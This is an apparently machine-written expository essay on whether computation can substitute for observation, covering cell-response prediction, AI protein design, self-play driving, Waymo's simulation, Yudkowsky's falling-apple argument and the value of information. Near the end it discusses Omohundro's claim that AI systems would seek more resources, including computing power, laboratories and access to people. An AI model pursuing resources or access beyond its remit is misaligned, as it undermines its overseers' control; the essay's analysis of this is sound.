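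### Predicting how cells respond

The molecules in a cell obey the same equations as any others, but there are far too many of them to simulate a cell from those equations. Biologists instead switch genes on or off and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million pairs, so a program that could predict the effects of untested combinations would save many experiments.

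In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models on this task. Five were foundation models, already trained on large collections of cell measurements. One data set recorded the effects of activating 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs.

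The comparison included a baseline that adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating one gene doubles the activity of a third and activating another quadruples it, the baseline predicts an eightfold increase for the pair. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this baseline. The baseline can't predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding interactions than a second baseline that always predicted no change.

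For single genes that the models had not seen activated or switched off, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear baseline,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y holds the measured responses, G describes the genes whose activity is measured, P describes the genes that the experimenters alter, W holds the weights to be learned, and *b* is each gene's average. No deep-learning model consistently beat this baseline or even the average response. The linear model did best when its description of the altered genes came from similar experiments on another type of cell. Descriptions from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. Observing what happens after an intervention was evidently more useful here than a much larger record of cells that nobody had altered.

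In October 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues at Shift Bioscience replied that the scoring was at fault. If only 50 of 10,000 genes respond, a prediction of no change is right for 99.5% of the genes. Using measures that gave more weight to the responding genes, they found that several deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines such as the average response. Their criticism of the scoring is fair, though the average is easy to beat. The Arc Institute had also reported in June 2025 that its State model, trained on more than 100 million cells from such experiments, beat simple baselines at predicting responses in new types of cells. Both results suggest that the models learn something real about cells, but State was trained on far more observations of interventions.

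### Designing proteins to test

A protein designer can tolerate a high error rate if testing each candidate is fairly cheap. A common goal is a protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins made from GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

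About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). If each design independently had that chance of binding, a laboratory testing 20 designs would have a 90% chance of finding at least one binder. Random proteins bind far less often. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak found that about one in 10¹¹ bound ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but computation has clearly removed nearly all the useless candidates.

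It did not identify which designs were in the 11%, so the laboratory still had to make and test them. RFdiffusion, a specialised program trained on measured protein structures, had already achieved 19% in 2023, though on a different set of five targets. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, which must also be safe and effective in the body.

### Learning to drive without human examples

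A car's movement is fairly easy to simulate, but the behavior of other road users is not. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested how far copies of a program can replace real road users. Their simulator, Apple's GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on one of eight synthetic maps. A single network controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

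The simulator varies the traffic by giving each road user its own mix of rewards for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying signals. Some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's destination or rewards, so the policy has to handle unexpected behavior.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of human drivers. It took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or less than about $8,000 in total. The same policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

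These results provide limited evidence about driving among people. Two of the benchmarks start from recorded human traffic, but simple driving rules then control the other cars. In a separate test, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, whereas Americans average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first. The simulator left out perception and gave the policy the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with at most some added noise. People also wrote the rewards for obeying traffic lights, so the policy did not have to discover those rules.

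Later work raises doubts about how much self-play itself contributed. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled its own car and up to ten others with one that controlled a single car in the same simulator. Their average scores were similar, although the self-play version had trained for twice as many updates. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with free software, for eventual driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not perform as well as GIGAFLOW's.

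Perception may be the easier gap to close between simulation and reality. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned to drive from simulated camera images and then worked with real-world images after a small adjustment.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving is partly a cooperative game, so self-play may settle on habits that people don't share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data it takes to correct this. They trained a small network to imitate recorded drivers, then trained a policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitator, much as Diplodocus learned to play Diplomacy with people. The only rewards were +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training used 20 billion simulated steps,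 or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

They tested the policies in 10,000 recorded nine-second scenes, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The imitation-only program in the last two rows is SMART, a leading program of that kind.

| Human driving data | Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road |
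| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with penalty | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 30 minutes | Imitation only | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| 52 days | Imitation only | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours did no better. The overall success rate hardly changed, because the policy left the road more often. The benefit is clearer in how the policy drove, as it kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. The share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%.

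A small sample may be enough because a convention, such as which side of the road to use, contains little information. Self-play can supply the far larger amount of practice a program needs to handle traffic. The simulated scenes also took their maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings, so the human contribution was larger than the 30 minutes.

The replayed drivers also never react, so the test can't show whether a real driver would have braked or given way. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains unknown how well the results carry over to real roads.

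### How Waymo combines real and simulated miles

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, uses both road data and simulation throughout development. Its engineers simulate situations its cars have recorded on the road, vary the speeds and positions, and run new versions of the software through them. By February 2026, the cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reported billions of miles in simulation. That month it introduced a learned world model, adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates camera and laser-sensor data for events its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado.

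In a 2022 experiment, Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. Imitation alone was good enough in easy situations, which the recordings covered well, but adding simulated practice reduced failures by more than 38% in the hardest ones.

Simulation can't replace the evidence from the real miles. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars were in about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but such crashes are so rare that the true reduction could have been as small as 39%. Fatal crashes are even rarer, at roughly 1.09 per 100 million miles for American drivers, so a company would need about 275 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars have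 a lower rate. Simulated miles count towards that total only if the company already knows that its simulated road users behave like real ones.

### Separating the effects of observation and computation

The Waymo comparison measures the whole system, including its sensors, maps, recorded driving, simulated practice and choice of where to operate. Waymo changes several of these at once, so a falling crash rate doesn't show how much any one of them contributed. Similarly, the hurricane center's official forecasts have drawn on AI models since 2025, so comparing those forecasts with the models' own doesn't compare unaided people with a machine.

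There are also fewer independent tests than forecasts, because predictions for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together. The 2025 Atlantic hurricane season had 13 storms, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), and forecasters issued many predictions for each. Grosso and colleagues contrast particle physics, where a collider can repeat a collision 40 million times a second, with cosmology, which has only one universe to observe. A hurricane season is closer to the cosmology case.

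Weather services can get around part of this by rerunning old forecasts with some of the observations left out. When ECMWF left out all reports from aircraft, its short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at flight altitudes became up to 15% worse. The test works because forecasts do not affect the weather. Waymo could replay a recorded journey with one sensor switched off, but once the simulated car took a different path, the recording would no longer show how the people around it would have reacted.

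## Arguments on how far reasoning can replace observation and what computing power is then worth

DeepMind's weather network learned from about 57,000 snapshots of the globe, and Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles by early 2026. A far more capable reasoner might learn as much from much less data. Nobody can test this yet, so the debate relies on thought experiments, the history of science and simple counting.

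### How much a falling apple reveals

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world full of geniuses that receives a message from outside its universe. Stars brighten or dim once a second, and each change carries one bit. After about seven weeks, the 4,194,304 bits form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the time the third arrives, physicists have worked out much of the physics of a five-dimensional universe. For the senders, who live far more slowly, the pictures are successive frames of a video.

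Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that data limit what can be inferred, since one bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits can at best single out one possibility in 2ⁿ. But people fall far short of this limit. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that would need infinite computing power, covers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. If a program for general relativity takes 8,000 bits, its starting weight is 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. A small webcam picture of 640 × 480 pixels has 7.4 million bits before compression, apparently more than enough to overcome that weight.

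A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that too many theories fit the same few frames. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, so it looks less plausible than the others. Two apples falling side by side without moving closer together even seem to be evidence against masses attracting each other.

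Two apples attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. If they weighed 100 grams each and were half a metre apart, they would move about 2.7 millionths of a millimetre closer in ten seconds. If each recording measured their distance to within a millimetre, detecting this movement by the two-standard-error criterion would take about 560 billion ten-second recordings. Even then, a slight air current that always pushed the apples together could produce the same result, and more recordings would not average it out.

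Most of the 7.4 million bits in a picture therefore don't help to choose between theories of gravity. The data favour one theory over another only to the extent that it makes them more probable. Over three frames, the apple falls about two centimetres, and Newton's and Einstein's theories predict positions that differ by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. The frames provide practically zero bits for choosing between them, so the odds stay where they started. Those odds are about 1,000 to 1 against general relativity if it takes ten more bits to write down than Newton's theory, and about 10³⁰¹ to 1 if it takes 1,000 more.

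Both writers seem partly right. A reasoner with enough computing power could put general relativity on its list of possible theories, as Yudkowsky claims, but it could do so from mathematics alone and would hardly need the apple. Identifying it as the correct theory takes other observations, as titotal argues. A real picture does contain more than the apple's motion. The way light reflects and bends in a drop of water might suggest a theory of light, which might in turn lead to relativity. It is hard to judge how far this could go. titotal's two pictures, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics programs that contained no theory of gravity.

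Einstein's own work is better evidence that a strong reasoner can learn a lot from little data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explained this in 1915, before anyone had measured the other effects it predicts. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines a history in which physicists instead patch Newton's theory repeatedly, then insist that nobody could have found the final equations from Mercury alone. Zahavy (2026) also uses Einstein as a case study in *LLMs can't jump*, arguing that data compression can't explain discoveries made when data are scarce.

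Einstein had little data, but it bore directly on the problems he was working on. It included centuries of telescope records and precise experiments on light and falling bodies. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes giving a machine only what people knew before a discovery like Einstein's and checking whether it reaches the same insight. This would directly measure what reasoning contributes, provided that the training data contained no trace of the answer.

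### Theories, constants and the present state

A reasoner with the right theory still needs the values of the theory's constants. At 30 frames a second and with millimetre errors, three frames determine the apple's acceleration to within about 22%. More frames would reduce this uncertainty, but however many there were, they could not determine G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity everywhere. The acceleration depends on G multiplied by the Earth's mass, so a larger G and a lighter Earth could produce the same video. Henry Cavendish separated the two in 1798 by measuring the pull of lead balls weighing about 160 kg each, in an apparatus shielded from draughts.

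The present state of the world usually takes many more bits to describe than either the theory or its constants. The laws of the atmosphere fit on a page, yet ECMWF's forecasting system uses about 60 million observations a day to estimate the atmosphere's current state. A superintelligence might find better laws in the archives, but it could not work out this morning's wind over the Pacific from them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that limits on a reasoner with unlimited computing power also apply to everything less capable. One such limit is the growth of small errors in chaotic systems such as pinball.

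Yudkowsky's story can support this side too. After the first picture, two theories survive years of study by the world's best minds. One of them fails within the first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering. Later the humans read the aliens' physics papers and need an alien to mix some vials before they can build anything.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks in the same way what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and used to work in biology, gives five answers:

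- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to untangle.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- The laws of physics are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

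The first limit is waiting that thinking cannot shorten. If such waiting takes up a share *w* of a project's duration, faster thinking can speed the project up by at most a factor of 1/*w*. A ten-year project with three years of unavoidable waiting could go at most 3.3 times as fast.

Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because intelligence can gradually work around most of the limits. An AI can invent faster experiments, replace some animal tests with cell tests, or design the bigger accelerator that the physicists need. Many discoveries are also independent, so laboratories can pursue them at the same time. A commenter on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and argues that human-like robots alone could make physical experiments at least ten times faster.

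Better ideas can also reduce the number of observations needed. Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

Amodei cites CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from a bacterial immune system, as evidence that discoveries are limited more by ideas than by data. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use. This is a good example of something valuable left in old data, but a missed idea is easier to recognise once it has succeeded. In 1990, CRISPR would have been one of many ideas that someone still had to test in the laboratory, and most of them would have failed.

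### Feedback from real work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a stricter limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that an AI system can't remove the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI by improving its own design, because those obstacles lie outside the system. One obstacle, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is the need to learn from real use. To book travel reliably, for instance, a program has to encounter the unusual cases that come up in real organisations and learn from its failures. This takes time, and customers may not want to put up with the failures. Narayanan adds that mistakes do little harm in some tasks, such as drafting a report, and a lot in others, such as spending someone's money. In slides for a World Bank conference, he gives the example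 of self-driving cars, which took decades.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, replies that a program might use games, code and simulations to learn how to learn, and then need very little practice in each real job. Narayanan agrees that such a program would count strongly against the speed limit. The robot trials offer some evidence for both sides. The language model that practised only in simulation carried its skills over to a real robot, but most of its successes depended on practising simulated versions of the test tasks.

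Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that computing power helps much with predicting events such as elections. A computer can search far more lines of play in chess than a person can, but they think a trained team with simple tools can already extract nearly everything the available data contain about an election. That may be true of elections, since there have been few of them. But meteorologists had studied their records for decades, and DeepMind's network, trained on those records, still gained about a day of lead time over the best physics-based forecasts.

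*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies the argument to an AI company whose systems improve themselves inside a data centre. Reed claims that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs no record of the work exists. The web is full of code, but its material on negotiating or managing a company is mostly advice and commentary. Training on this is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulation doesn't help either, because a simulator can't contain what customers want before they have chosen.

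Self-play has the same difficulty with human conventions, and the same remedy may work here. A program can practise adapting to many different simulated customers and then observe the real ones. In the cooking game, a program trained with varied artificial partners worked better with people than one trained on a model of human play. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop a general method of this kind without varied real problems to test it on. The cooking game is too simple to settle the question, but it shows that a program can learn to adapt to people before it encounters any.

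### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, who introduced Dyna, made a related case in a 2025 essay, *The Era of Experience*. They think AI has nearly used up what it can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science (Crouse 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They therefore argue that future agents should act over months or years and judge their actions by results in the world instead of by people's opinions. They expect this to produce far more data than the human data today's systems use, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*.

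Sutton defines experience as "the data you get when you interact with the world", in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. But AlphaProof, one of the essay's main examples, interacted with a proof checker, and more processors can supply more of that kind of experience. A health agent testing whether its advice improved someone's sleep gets one result per person per night, however many processors it has. The argument for learning from experience is strong in both cases, but computation can replace observation only in AlphaProof's.

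*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that an account based on rewards leaves out how much people also learn from each other through language. A count of bits supports this. The result of an evenly matched game without draws carries at most one bit, and the rules of chess take perhaps 2,400. An agent that saw only results would therefore need thousands of games to work out the rules, however capable it was, while a reader can get them from a leaflet. Marcus Hutter drew a similar conclusion about an ideal agent built on Solomonoff induction in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He writes that the agent would need feedback on individual moves to learn even noughts and crosses in a realistic time, and suggests teaching it good moves for harder games.

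### AI research, where the experiment is a computation

An experiment in AI research is itself a computation, since the researcher trains a network and measures how well it does. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow. The AI researcher also tests the actual program rather than a simulation of it, so there is no reality gap. More processors therefore allow more observations as well as more reasoning, and AI research might speed up even if the rest of the world does not.

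Reed's objection still applies to the choice of what to measure. An automated researcher can measure exactly how a new model scores on a test, but it can't establish whether the test reflects useful work. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects.

Experiments also need processors. A company with a fixed number must divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers propose. If experiments are scarcer, a better researcher helps mainly by choosing them well. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes this skill as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher with good judgement learns more from each run.

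Halving the number of runs a researcher needs for the same progress is worth as much as doubling the processors available for experiments. The post also quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, which claims that without better choice of experiments, limited hardware and delays would cause sharply diminishing returns to research.

Part of this skill is judging a proposal before anyone runs it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The correct answers are those researchers' judgements, which a model can't discover by running an experiment. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 48% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. Each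 figure has a standard error of about five points, so the gain from extra reasoning is likely but not certain.

Economists and forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would stop automated research from accelerating. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the usual model. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same processors, and these researchers find still better algorithms. If the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it, each round should take less time than the last. But a thousand researchers working in parallel are not equivalent to one working a thousand times faster. A project that needs twelve training runs, each lasting a month and building on the previous result, takes a year however many researchers are available.

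In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Labour replaced it easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. Choosing experiments better would ease a shortage of computing power, because researchers would learn more from the same processors, but it would not shorten a series of runs that have to happen in order.

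### The value of information and the value of computation

Ronald Howard, a decision theorist at Stanford, defined the value of information in 1966. It is how much better an agent expects to do if it can observe something before it decides:

value of information = E[max U(a | observation)] − max E[U(a)],

where U(a) is the payoff of action *a*, E is an average over what the agent thinks might be true, and the maximum is over the available actions. The cost of observing comes off this amount.

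Suppose the gambler in the die bet thinks the die is equally likely to be fair, which makes the bet worth 3.5 cents per dollar, or loaded, which makes it lose 4.4 cents. On average the bet loses 0.4 cents, so the gambler declines and gets nothing. Someone who knew which die it was would accept half the time and average 1.8 cents per dollar, so the information is worth that much. Over a thousand one-dollar bets it is worth about $18, so the gambler could pay a little under a cent for each of the 2,000 rolls needed to distinguish the two dice. If the bet were also profitable with the loaded die, the information would be worth nothing, because it could not change the decision.

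Howard's formula assumes that the agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so it assigns no value to thinking. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice, minus the loss from the time it takes. A gambler might know that the die is fair but not have done the arithmetic, and consider a gain of 3.5 cents and a loss of 4.4 cents equally likely. Doing the arithmetic is then worth the same 1.8 cents, and any computation after that is worth nothing.

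### When more computing power is worth having

The division of an agent's loss into planning error and model error suggests a simple formula for comparing the two. Suppose the loss is

1/√C + 1/√N,

where C is the amount of computation and N the number of observations. The square roots are only an illustration, though the second matches the way sampling error shrinks. With C at a million and N at ten thousand, the loss is 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.011. A hundred times more computation saves 0.0009, while a hundred times more observation saves 0.009.

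The best way to divide the agent's budget depends on prices. For a given budget, the loss is smallest when the last dollar spent on each resource reduces the loss by the same amount. This happens when C/N equals the price of an observation divided by the price of a unit of computation, raised to the power of 2/3. If an observation costs 1,000 times as much as a unit of computation, the best ratio is 100, so the agent in the example already divides its budget optimally, spending ten dollars out of every eleven on observation. If computation then becomes a hundred times cheaper, redividing the same budget optimally lowers the loss by only about 10%, from 0.011 to 0.0098.

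An exact simulator removes the second term, so the agent can spend its whole budget on computation, eleven times as much as before, and its loss falls to 0.0003. Each hundredfold drop in the price of computation then cuts the loss by 90%. A company working on mathematics with a proof checker is in roughly this position, while a company testing drugs is closer to the first example.

Competition strengthens the incentive to buy computing power. In Hex, the program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games, so each player has a reason to keep buying more. Two forecasters with the same 10,000 observations have less reason to do so, because a hundred times as much computing power would lower a forecaster's loss only from 0.011 to 0.0101.

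Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would seek more resources, including computing power. The formula suggests that the strength of the incentive to seek computing power depends on the problem. An agent that has to learn about the physical world would gain more from laboratories, sensors or access to people than from extra computing power, at least until it had enough observations.

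However, the formula understates the value of computation because it treats computation and observation as separate. A better reasoner learns more from each observation. If the hundredfold increase in computation made every observation twice as informative, the second term would fall from 0.01 to 0.0071. That reduction of 0.0029 is more than three times the direct reduction of 0.0009. Some of the gain can come from old records, as with CRISPR, the weather archives and the language models that learned more from a fixed amount of text.

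The rest comes from choosing better experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average, because each test rules out only one sample. A laboratory that can mix samples needs ten. It numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 in binary, and for each of the ten digits it tests a mixture of all the samples that have a 1 in that place. The ten results give the binary digits of the infected sample's number. No test depends on another, so the laboratory can run them all at once. Further thought cannot reduce the number of tests below ten, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations.
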